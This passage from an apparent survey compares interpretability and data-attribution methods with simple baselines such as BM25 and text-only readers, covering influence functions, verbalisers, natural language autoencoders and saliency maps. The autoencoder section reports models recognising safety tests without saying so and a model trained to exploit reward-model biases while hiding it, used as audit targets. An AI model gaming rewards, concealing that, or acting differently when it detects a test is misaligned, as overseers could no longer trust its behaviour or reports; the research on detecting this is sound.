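Redundant data can hide an effect even without noise. If a corpus contains 20 near-copies of the Canberra sentence, removing one of them may change nothing, and a method that scores each copy near zero correctly predicts this. *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) discusses how near-duplicates can shrink the measured effect of an example. Removing all the copies together is more informative, as is removing every sentence that shows a pattern, which Sindlinger and colleagues did.

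### Cost and small models

These repetitions require a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues created 540 altered datasets for their image tests. *LoRIF* (2026) used 2,550 training runs to test the removal of 50 examples from a small language model's training set of 1,024 short texts. This much retraining is impractical for a large model, so researchers often test a small one and assume that the result applies to the large one.

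In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) checked this assumption by training language models of different sizes on ten datasets. Changing the dataset generally affected a model with 57 million parameters much as it affected one with 760 million, although the smaller model used 175 times less compute. With 370 times less compute, the correlation was weaker on two question-answering tests. For image classifiers, they computed TRAK scores on networks up to 1,000 times smaller than the one they wanted to explain, and the LDS fell only from 0.21 to 0.19.

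These results are encouraging for broad changes, such as replacing web text with Wikipedia, but they are weaker evidence about removing ten documents, and the largest language model was still small by current standards. Comparisons with BM25 need particular caution because Grosse and colleagues found that influential passages shared words with the query in a small model and themes in a large one. If that reflects how the models learn, removing the documents BM25 picks will affect a small model more than a large one, and a test on the small model will overrate word search. Running the test at two or three model sizes would show whether BM25's results get worse as the model grows.

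## Comparing explanation tools with a reader who sees only the text

A tester can evaluate a verbaliser by measuring how well its sentences help someone answer questions about the model, since its output contains no pixels or documents to remove. The simple baseline is a capable language model that answers the same questions from the input text alone. The same comparison works for other tools whose output an investigator reads, such as labelled SAE features.

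### How activations reach a verbaliser

Li and colleagues tested two methods of passing activations from one model, the target, to a verbaliser.

Patchscopes, which Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced in 2024, needs no training if the verbaliser is a copy of the target. A program runs the target on a text and saves the last token's activation at one layer. It then runs the verbaliser on a second prompt, such as "The name of the city is", and overwrites one of its activations with the saved one. The verbaliser continues the sentence. The program repeats this for every layer of the verbaliser and collects one answer per layer.

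Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), from Pan and colleagues, first trains the verbaliser on questions about activations whose answers the researchers know. It takes every text token's activations from one layer of the target and inserts them into the verbaliser's first layer. The verbaliser then gives a single answer to a question about them.

### A tie that was nearly inevitable

Li and colleagues used six kinds of facts that earlier researchers had chosen for testing verbalisers. For example, the target was given a text that mentioned the United States, and the verbaliser had to name the currency. An answer counted as correct if the right word appeared in its first 20 tokens. The text-only reader was the same language model, given the text and the question.

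| Method | Average accuracy, Llama 3 | Average accuracy, Ministral |
|---|---|---|
| LIT | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Patchscopes came last even though it got credit if any of its many answers was right. On Llama 3, LIT was significantly better than the text-only reader at naming athletes' sports and positions, and significantly worse at naming the countries that dishes come from.

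The tie between LIT and the text-only reader is weak evidence that LIT can't read activations. The reader and the target were the same model, so the reader had already learned whatever the target had learned about currencies. The activations could therefore hardly contain a better answer for a verbaliser to report.

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues tested whether a verbaliser could get its answers by recovering the text. They trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to rebuild a text from its activations, then gave Llama 3 the rebuilt text and the question. Average accuracy was 0.64, the same as LIT's, when the text was rebuilt from every token's activation, and about 0.3 when it was rebuilt from a single token's. Patchscopes scored 0.38 with all its attempts, but only about 0.1 when limited to one layer of each model. A verbaliser could therefore do this well by recovering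 the text and answering from general knowledge, although the experiment doesn't show that verbalisers work this way.

### Questions the text can't answer

To show privileged access, a test needs questions that the target can answer and the text-only reader can't. Suppose the target has wrongly learned that Australia's capital is Sydney, while the verbaliser has learned that it is Canberra. Both models see the text "The capital of Australia is". If the verbaliser reports "Canberra", it has used its own knowledge. If it reports "Sydney" only when it has the target's activations, the answer must have come from those activations. Li and colleagues suggest building tests from disagreements like this one.

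In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) similarly argues that a monitoring tool that reads activations can outperform a transcript reader only on claims the transcript does not settle.

For their own test, Li and colleagues invented people and trained the target on biographies and interviews that the verbaliser had never seen. In the first version, each person's country and tastes fitted their name. LIT named the right country for 72% of them, compared with 36% for the text-only reader. Despite this apparent privileged access, LIT's accuracy on countries fell to 3% when the researchers shuffled the facts so that names gave no clue. With activations from the model trained on shuffled facts, the verbaliser's answers matched the original facts more often than the shuffled ones. In a third version, all names and attributes were fantasy, and both verbalisers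 scored zero on all six attributes.

The researchers then trained the verbaliser on the fantasy facts as well, this time with at most ten possible answers per attribute. The table gives accuracy averaged over the six attributes.

| Models that had learned the facts | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|
| Target and verbaliser | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Verbaliser only | 0.37 | 0.27 |

The verbalisers did just as well when the target had learned none of the facts. If they had been describing the target, the scores in the second row would be close to zero, apart from lucky guesses.

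This is stronger evidence than the earlier zeros, which have another possible explanation. A simple classifier trained directly on the activations of a target that had learned the facts was right only 18% to 38% of the time, depending on the attribute. The activations may therefore have contained too little of what the target had learned for any verbaliser to report it. Li and colleagues also note that they used fairly small models, with about eight billion parameters.

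### Natural language autoencoders

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic published natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe activations without needing a question. An NLA uses two copies of the target model. The first, the verbaliser, receives one activation in place of a token's embedding and writes four or five short passages about it. The second, cut off at the layer the activation came from, rebuilds the activation from those passages. Both copies first train on summaries that Claude wrote of the text leading up to each activation. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbaliser when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. The finished NLAs for three Claude models explained 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

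This design partly addresses the objection that verbalisers answer from the text. There is no question to suggest an answer, and a description has fewer than 500 tokens, so it can't reproduce a long input in full. Descriptions still sometimes quote whole sentences from the input.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first checked whether a reader could work out known facts, such as a user's occupation, from the descriptions. Scores improved during training, though on one task only from 83% to 86%. The researchers acknowledge that a language model with the full input would probably do well on all these tasks, so they use the scores only to compare NLAs with each other.

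Their other checks are harder to pass by reading the text alone. In one, the NLA's description suggested that Claude Opus 4.6, which was completing a couplet, planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers rewrote the description to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model then switched its rhyme about half the time. In another check, a system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one. Changing "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description made the model give odd numbers more often than a random change to the activation did.

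Šekrst and Geld (2026) read these results more cautiously in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. The added difference carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond to it much as it would to a new instruction. In that case, the activation is causally connected to the choice, but it could represent a belief, a task instruction or a tendency towards some output.

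NLAs may also show that a model recognises a safety test without mentioning it. References to being tested appeared in the descriptions for more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those the model itself never mentioned a test. There is no ground truth for what the model believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether this measure moved in the expected direction:

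- It was higher on evaluations than on most ordinary use.
- It rose or fell when they pushed the model's activations towards or away from a direction associated with being tested.
- It stayed the same or fell when they rewrote the prompts to look more realistic.

A text-only reader might well pass the first and third checks, because test prompts often read differently from real ones. The second check is more informative because the prompt stays the same. But Šekrst and Geld point out that all three results would also be consistent with an activation that represents artificial-looking prompts.

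The last check was an audit of a model that had been trained on fabricated research about the biases of reward models, which grade answers during training. The model had then been trained to exploit those biases and hide that it was doing so. Investigating agents with an NLA could find this root cause without the training data, while SAEs did not reliably help. When the agents could search the pretraining text containing the fabricated research, searching alone worked well and the NLA added nothing.

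The verbaliser in this audit was a copy of the audited model, so it had learned the same fabricated research. Li and colleagues' results suggest that its descriptions could have come from the shared weights as well as from the activations. This possibility is a minor concern for someone looking for a hidden goal, because the weights are the audited model's own, but a serious one for a claim that the model was representing the goal at a particular moment.

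### Good reconstruction with false descriptions

Training an NLA doesn't directly reward true statements. Šekrst and Geld argue that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about it. If the verbaliser always wrote "a recipe for soup" for texts about Korean history, the reconstructor could learn to match that phrase to the activations from those texts.

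In *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders*, an NLA that began training with implausible statements reached nearly the same reconstruction accuracy as ordinary NLAs, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible.

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured the information and the errors in four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. From a description alone, a language model could pick the text's true continuation out of ten candidates 97% to 99% of the time. But 76% to 93% of the claims in the descriptions contradicted the source text or had no support in it. When the researchers trained their own NLAs, the share of such claims rose as reconstruction improved, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of false claims.

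A claim can be true even if the text doesn't support it. For example, a correct description of what the model plans to write next would often have no support in the text so far. The claims that could reveal privileged information are therefore the hardest to check against the text.

Denamganaï tested whether a description helps to tell a true account of an activation from a false one, using an NLA's own reconstructor as the judge. The reconstructor picked the right account over accounts of other conversations in all 320 comparisons, but it picked the right account over a version with one claim changed only 60.2% of the time (standard error 6.7 points; guessing gives 50%). The experiment assumes that the NLA's original description is true, which is doubtful given what Lek and colleagues found, so some apparent mistakes may be cases where neither version was right.

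### Predicting the effect of an edit

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether interpretability tools help investigators work out why a model did something. Its pipeline, CHIVE, runs a model on prompts that come mostly from real users, looks for unexpected behaviour, and edits the prompts to find the cause. For instance, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 responses. The function's parameters were misleadingly named "max" and "min". When the pipeline renamed them "a" and "b", the error occurred in only 1 of 30.

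For each edit, the claim to be tested is that the edit changes the behaviour. The researchers counted a claim as true if the behaviour's frequency moved by at least 50 percentage points and as false if it moved by at most 15. A predictor model read the transcript and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some runs it could also make up to five calls to an activation oracle (a verbaliser that answers questions), an NLA or an SAE. These tools could read activations but not alter them, because altering them would come close to running the experiment.

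The table gives results for 1,294 claims about Gemma. The score is the chance that a predictor rates a random true claim as more likely than a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Predictor's information | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
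| With SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and the NLA and the SAE made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. The tools also didn't help with a second target model or when the predictor could make more calls.

The explanation tools' outputs influenced the predictions. In one case, Gemma called a Twitch tool with the channel name "xqc", which it had copied from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The NLA's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. In another case, the descriptions revealed a memorised association and corrected the prediction.

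The cause appeared explicitly in the NLA outputs for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. Weaker hints were more common, but they added almost no information beyond the transcript. The NLA outputs also made the predictor more likely to predict no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% for edits that changed the behaviour and rose from 74% to 81% for edits that didn't.

The same researchers tried a text-only comparison on four case studies from the NLA paper. They described each behaviour to two Claude models trained before the paper came out and asked for five possible causes. For every behaviour, the cause suggested by the NLA was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. An investigator could probably have thought of these causes without an NLA, although a list of guesses doesn't show which one is right. The researchers also knew the answers when they wrote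 the descriptions, which may have made guessing easier.

Karvonen and colleagues call their evaluation a proxy, because anyone who can run the model could try the edit directly. In a comment on the forum version, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, one of the researchers calls the evaluation a fair test that lowered their opinion of the tools. They still expect interpretability to help most where behavioural experiments are impractical. For example, it is hard to stage a realistic chance to kill someone and see whether a model holds back only because it recognises a test.

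The tools had also helped in earlier audits of models with planted quirks. There, the quirk often appears in the activations as a concept that is absent from the prompt, so a text-only reader would miss it. In CHIVE, the cause is always in the prompt. Anthropic's safety reports use these tools on questions with no known answer, mostly without comparing them with a transcript reader. The researchers advise treating causal claims based on the tools as suggestive evidence only.

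The transcript-only scores of about 0.8 left room for improvement, but nobody knows how much a tool could raise them, since some effects may be unpredictable without running the edit. A useful control would be to give the predictor the pipeline's own explanation of the behaviour, leaving out the result of the tested edit. If that didn't raise the score either, the test would be a poor way to detect a good explanation.

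### Known rules and an equal budget

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, included such a control. They trained 720 copies of a two-billion-parameter model to make yes-or-no decisions from ten facts, such as a car's age, price and colour. Each copy learned a hidden rule that used one to four of the facts. A third of the copies also learned to explain their rule correctly, a third learned to give a false explanation based on irrelevant facts, and the rest learned no explanation.

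Each agent saw ten inputs with the model's decisions and had to predict the model's decisions on 90 more. Some agents also received the output of one tool, computed on the same ten inputs. The baseline agents, which received no tool output, therefore had the same number of examples as every tool.

Zhong and colleagues prove that, for an agent that makes the best possible use of its information, any tool can raise accuracy by at most √(I/2). Here I is the information, in nats, that the tool's output gives about the model's decision beyond what the agent already has. If I is 0.005, the gain can't exceed 5 percentage points. If the examples and explanations already determine the decision, I is zero for every tool, including a perfect one.

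The table gives the percentage of correct predictions. Relevance patching is related to layer-wise relevance propagation, and the logit lens converts activations into scores for possible next words.

| Extra information | No explanation | Correct explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
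| Gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Vote among possible decision trees | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

Correct explanations raised accuracy by almost nine points, so the test can detect useful information. The failure of the SAE features and the logit lens is therefore more informative than the tie in Li and colleagues' first test. However, the SAEs came from the original model and may have lacked features for rules that the copies learned later.

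Relevance patching and plain gradients helped in all three conditions. Their scores depended strongly on whether a fact belonged to the rule. Logit lens scores depended mostly on which fact was being scored, whether or not the model used it.

The gradient's success is less impressive given the last row of the table, where a program did about as well without using the model's internals. The program looked for decision trees consistent with the ten examples and took a majority vote, so it had the advantage of knowing that the rules were trees. Relevance patching still beat the program in every condition and was clearly better at identifying which facts mattered.

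The number of examples also affects how much a tool can contribute. When explanations were missing or false, relevance patching led the baseline by about 10 points with three examples, roughly double its lead with ten. Zhong and colleagues didn't test verbalisers, but their models would suit such a test, because a verbaliser that named the right facts when the model's own explanation was false would be providing information that the text doesn't contain.

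## Judging the results and deciding what an explanation can be used for

The checks often give conflicting results. For example, an influence method may respond to the model's weights, produce a ranking much like BM25's, and still do slightly better than BM25 in the retraining test. A tester has to judge how much the method adds to the baseline and whether that is enough for the intended use.

### What remains after the baseline

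Suppose a tester picks 100 groups of training documents and records three numbers for each: the method's total score, BM25's total score, and the change in the model's answer after retraining without the group. The method's scores may correlate with this effect only because both depend on shared words. Partial correlation removes the part that the baseline accounts for:

r(M,E | B) = [ r(M,E) − r(M,B) · r(B,E) ] / √[ (1 − r(M,B)²) · (1 − r(B,E)²) ]

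Here M is the method, E is the effect of retraining, and B is the baseline. If the baseline were the only link between the method and the effect, we would expect their correlation to be r(M,B) · r(B,E).

In this invented example, the method correlates with the baseline at 0.8, and the baseline correlates with the effect at 0.5. Their product is 0.40, and the denominator is 0.52. The last column gives the share of the variation in effects that the two scores explain together, compared with 25% for the baseline alone.

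| Correlation of method and effect | Partial correlation | Explained by baseline and method together |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0 | 25.0% |
| 0.45 | 0.10 | 25.7% |
| 0.60 | 0.38 | 36.1% |

At 0.45, the method looks almost as good as BM25, but someone who already has BM25's scores would gain next to nothing from it.

The same number can be computed by predicting both the method's scores and the effects from the baseline's scores, with a separate straight-line fit for each, and then correlating the errors of the two predictions. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) uses this procedure and converts the values to ranks first for a Spearman version. Ranks are probably the better choice for BM25, because a few very high scores could otherwise dominate the result. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) applies the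 calculation to images. It compares which regions matter to two classifiers while controlling for a third, and reports partial correlations of 0.76 to 0.97.

An imperfect baseline makes the method look better than it is. Suppose the method, BM25 and the effect correlate with how well the topics match at 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6, and have nothing else in common. The partial correlation between the method and the effect, controlling for BM25, is 0.21, although the method measures nothing except topic. Controlling for both BM25 and an outside embedding would remove more of this correlation.

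A single partial correlation over all documents can also hide a real contribution if the method helps only with documents that share few words with the query. Computing the correlation separately for documents with high and low BM25 scores would reveal this.

### Uncertainty and late choices

With 100 groups, the 95% confidence interval for the partial correlation of 0.10 runs from about −0.10 to 0.29, and the interval for 0.38 runs from 0.20 to 0.54. Distinguishing 0.10 from zero would take more than 400 groups. These intervals assume that the groups are independent, but groups tested on the same query or the same retrained models share errors, so the true intervals are wider. A tester can allow for this by repeatedly resampling whole queries and whole training runs with replacement and recomputing the result each time. If the method beats the baseline with some random seeds and loses to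 it with others, it is too early for a verdict.

Random controls need repetition too. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues argue that an explanation is a statistical estimate, so researchers should report its uncertainty and test it against networks that lack the supposed mechanism. They compute:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random networks)

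With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/21, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

They applied this test to simple classifiers that detect positive and negative film reviews from BERT's activations. The classifiers did far better than guessing at every layer, but they didn't differ significantly at any layer from classifiers trained on 100 random versions of BERT. When the task was to identify parts of speech, only the middle layers passed. The other layers also contain this information, but much of it is already in the words and remains after passing through random layers.

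A low p-value doesn't mean a large effect. In a third experiment, Méloux and colleagues predicted the locations of places from a small language model's activations. Predictions from the last layers were better than those from their random counterparts. The difference was highly statistically significant but small, because the embeddings of the place names alone explained about 45% of the variation.

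Collecting more data won't always narrow the explanations to one. If two pathways in a network can each produce an answer on their own, incompatible explanations may fit the evidence equally well. Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting all the explanations that fit instead of choosing one arbitrarily.

Choosing the baseline after seeing the results adds an error that these intervals don't include. Suppose ten versions of BM25 are equally good, and each measured score has an independent random error of about 2 points. The weakest of the ten will look about 3 points worse than it is, so a method that only equals BM25 will seem to beat it. If a critic picks the strongest version instead, the same method will seem to fall short. Real versions share much of their error, which reduces this bias but doesn't remove it.

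*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) avoids much of this problem through its design. It studies how language models learn grammatical patterns from sentences that don't contain them. For each pattern, the researchers compare three groups of these sentences from the same pool: the 60,000 most influential, BM25's top 60,000, and random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency. The groups differ only in how the researchers selected them.

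### Combinations of results

The readings below are starting points, since each result has more than one possible cause.

| Result | Likeliest reading | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| The output stays the same when all the weights are random | It comes from the input or the architecture | Compare it with the raw input and an edge filter, using a second similarity measure |
| The output changes with the weights but ties with the baseline in retraining | The method adds little for this task, or the model learned from text with matching words | Plant a cause that shares few words with the query |
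| The method beats the baseline only without distractors | It follows a kind of resemblance that the baseline misses, or averaging hides the evidence | Make distractors as long as the true documents and score each token separately |
| The method's list differs from the baseline's, but removing either has the same effect | The two lists contain different causes, or copies of the same one | Remove both lists together |
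| The baseline finds more statements of a fact, but the method's choices matter more in retraining | The model relies on indirect evidence, or the removal damages it in general | Measure the effect on unrelated answers |
| A verbaliser ties with a reader of the text | The text already answers the questions | Ask about something the model learned that the text doesn't reveal |
| The method's lead is smaller than its margin of error | Undecided | Add queries and training runs |

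### False alarms

A sound explanation method can look wrong because the model itself relies on surface cues, as did the models that judged sentence pairs by word overlap. In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained BERT to answer multiple-choice questions about a passage and then deleted the questions. The model kept its original answer in 64% of cases, mostly with little loss of confidence. A faithful saliency map for this model might well give the question little weight. The model probably ignores the question in fewer than 64% of cases, because some answers would match by chance and a model can use a question even when it could reach the same answer without it.

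Partial correlation can mislead in a similar way. If the model learned an answer from documents that share its wording, word overlap is part of the correct explanation, and controlling for BM25 removes it. A partial correlation near zero then shows that the method adds nothing to BM25, but not that the method's ranking is wrong. To check whether the ranking is wrong, the tester can apply the method to a second model that doesn't depend on wording. A faithful method should rank the same documents differently for the same query, while BM25's ranking can't change.

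The way a test alters the input can determine which method scores best, for text as well as images. Ju and colleagues compared three methods that score the words of a film review. Leave-one-out deletes a word and measures the change in the prediction. Marg averages over likely replacements for the word. HEDGE replaces the other words with blank padding. The table shows the average change in the model's confidence after altering the text in each of these ways. Higher is better.

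| Alteration in the test | Leave-one-out | Marg | HEDGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the important words | 0.541 | 0.477 | 0.466 |
| Replace the important words | 0.378 | 0.391 | 0.324 |
| Pad the unimportant words | 0.935 | 0.928 | 0.978 |

Each of the three methods scored best on the test that most resembled its own procedure, and a second measure gave the same result. Ju and colleagues conclude that nobody should use such tests to rank methods. This seems right for close rivals like these. A large lead over a simple baseline would be harder to dismiss if it held under several alterations.

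When replacing a few words with synonyms changes a method's scores, the model's reasoning may have changed too, so testers who reject the method for this may be wrong. Ju and colleagues built a classifier that selects a fifth of the words in a review and classifies the review from those words alone. By altering a tenth of the words in the review, they could make the classifier select entirely different words but give the same classification in 32% of reviews. A faithful explanation would have to change as well. Ju and colleagues searched for the worst cases, so ordinary rewording probably has a smaller effect.

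The score may also be too coarse to detect what the method found. If removing ten documents lowers the probability of an answer from 90% to 55%, a score that counts only changed answers misses the drop. Comparing average performance also doesn't show whether two methods behave alike on the same queries, as Schoenegger and Roth point out. If an influence method and BM25 each find the cause for 50 of 100 queries, they might succeed on the same 50, or on different ones and together cover all 100. A tester should count the queries on which only one of them succeeds before calling the result a tie.

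### Finding related text

Someone who only wants to see training text related to an answer doesn't need a causal claim, so a method that reduces to text search can still serve this purpose. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a public tool that openly works this way. It does the following:

1. Find the passages of a model's response that occur word for word in the training data.
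2. Keep the least common ones, which are usually long or contain rare words.
3. Fetch up to ten documents for each passage.
4. Rank the documents with BM25, using the prompt and response as the query.

The tool searches 3.2 billion documents in about 4.5 seconds per response. By comparison, Anders and colleagues estimate that computing the influence of a billion documents on 1,000 prompts would take about 20 days on 1,024 recent GPUs.

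For this use, the relevant measure is how well the documents fit the topic. On a scale from 0 to 3, a language model gave the tool's first result an average rating of 1.82 and its top five results an average of 1.50. When a model outputs the claim that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, a user can open the matching web pages and judge whether their sources are reliable.

Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the documents as causes of the response, or even as supporting evidence for it. They also justify the approach with the rule of thumb that texts with the same wording are likely to have been influential. This rule is a reasonable guess, but users could easily mistake it for a finding.

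Exact matching can fail even at finding sources. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the tool on computer code with renamed variables. Each new name interrupts the match, so for snippets longer than 15 tokens, the tool's mean reciprocal rank was 30 to 45 points lower than a competing search method's.

### When maps help people predict a model

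Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested whether saliency maps help people predict an image classifier's answers. They recruited 1,150 participants for three tasks:

- In the first, a classifier told huskies from wolves by the background.
- In the second, a classifier told apart leaves from two plant families that non-experts find hard to distinguish.
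- In the third, a classifier often confused kit foxes with red foxes.

Each participant studied 15 pictures labeled with the classifier's answers, usually with maps from one method. They then predicted the classifier's answers for new pictures without seeing any maps, so a map couldn't reveal the answer. As a simple baseline, one group studied maps computed from the picture alone.

The table gives accuracy relative to a group that saw no maps, so 1 means the maps made no difference. An asterisk marks a significant improvement over that group.

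| Maps shown | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computed from the picture alone | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion (covering parts of the picture) | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |

Grad-CAM clearly did better than the maps that ignored the classifier for huskies and wolves. The evidence that it beats this simple baseline is weaker for the leaves, because the differences were smaller and the significance tests compare each method with showing no maps. No method helped with the foxes.

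Colin and colleagues suggest that maps show which parts of an image a classifier uses but not what it detects there. Knowing that the husky classifier uses the background is enough to predict its output, but knowing that a fox classifier uses the ears doesn't reveal which ear shape it associates with which species. In support, they found that maps helped less when the marked regions of the two classes looked alike. They tested only three tasks, so other differences between the tasks could also explain the pattern.

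How faithful a method seemed in the deletion test didn't predict how much it helped people. Anyone who wants maps for human use therefore has to test them with people, and should include the maps that ignore the model in the test.

### What some maps can't settle

People often use attributions to judge what would happen if one input changed. For example, a rejected loan applicant might want to know whether a higher income would help. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that methods with two common properties can't reliably answer such questions:

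- Completeness means that the scores add up to the model's output minus its average output on the reference inputs.
- Linearity means that if the model simply adds up separate functions of each input, the score of each input depends only on its own function.

Integrated gradients has both properties. So does SHAP, which averages an input's contribution over many combinations of the other inputs.

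For example, suppose two models each take one input, with a reference value of 0 and an applicant's value of 1. One model computes x and the other computes 3x − 2x². Both output 0 at the reference and 1 for the applicant, so any method that satisfies completeness must give the input a score of 1 in both cases. But raising the applicant's value slightly would increase the first model's output and decrease the second's. The gradients at the applicant's value, 1 and −1, reflect this difference, while the scores do not.

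Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such pairs exist for any input and any two local behaviours, as long as the models are flexible enough, as ordinary neural networks are. In the worst case, a user who relies on the score alone does no better than guessing.

The theorem shows that the method fails on some models, not that it fails on most. It doesn't apply to linear models, and the gradient remains reliable for small enough changes. It also doesn't affect what these methods were designed to do, which is to divide the difference from the reference among the inputs.

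Failures can be common. For one family of simple curves, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the score has the wrong sign between 25% and 50% of the time. In experiments on eight datasets, integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to guessing in almost every case. The gradient sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not on images. The image tests covered only single pixels, so they are weaker evidence about larger regions.

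One recommended check is to change the input and run the model again. Suppose a 5% change in one input might move the output by 1%, and the output never changes faster than the input. By the formula given with this recommendation, five random trials would detect this more than 90% of the time. Checking ten inputs together takes about 20,000 trials, because the number of trials rises exponentially with the number of inputs.

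### Debugging, payment and audits

An engineer who is debugging a model needs a causal claim, but can usually test it directly. If BM25's top ten documents contain an error and retraining without them corrects the model, the engineer doesn't need an influence function. When a method and a baseline perform equally well, it makes sense to start with the one that takes less compute. If they succeed on different queries, it is better to use both. An unreliable attribution map can still suggest which part of an input to change, as long as the engineer makes the change and runs the model.

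Paying data owners according to their influence is more demanding, because every score affects someone's income and nobody can check every score by retraining. If the scores reduce to word overlap, owners could earn more by copying phrases that often appear in the model's answers. Even if the scores exactly measured the effect of removing each owner's data, owners who supply copies of the same fact could earn nothing. A payment scheme therefore needs scores that predict the effect of removing whole collections, and a rule for sharing credit among duplicates.

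In a safety audit, the greatest danger is false reassurance. Saliency maps can miss a cue that nobody suspects, so a clean result should reassure an auditor only to the extent that the method has detected planted problems of the same kind. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a hidden fault, and the method never raises a false alarm. A clean result lowers that chance only to about 15% if the method finds 30% of such faults, but to about 1% if it finds 95% of them.
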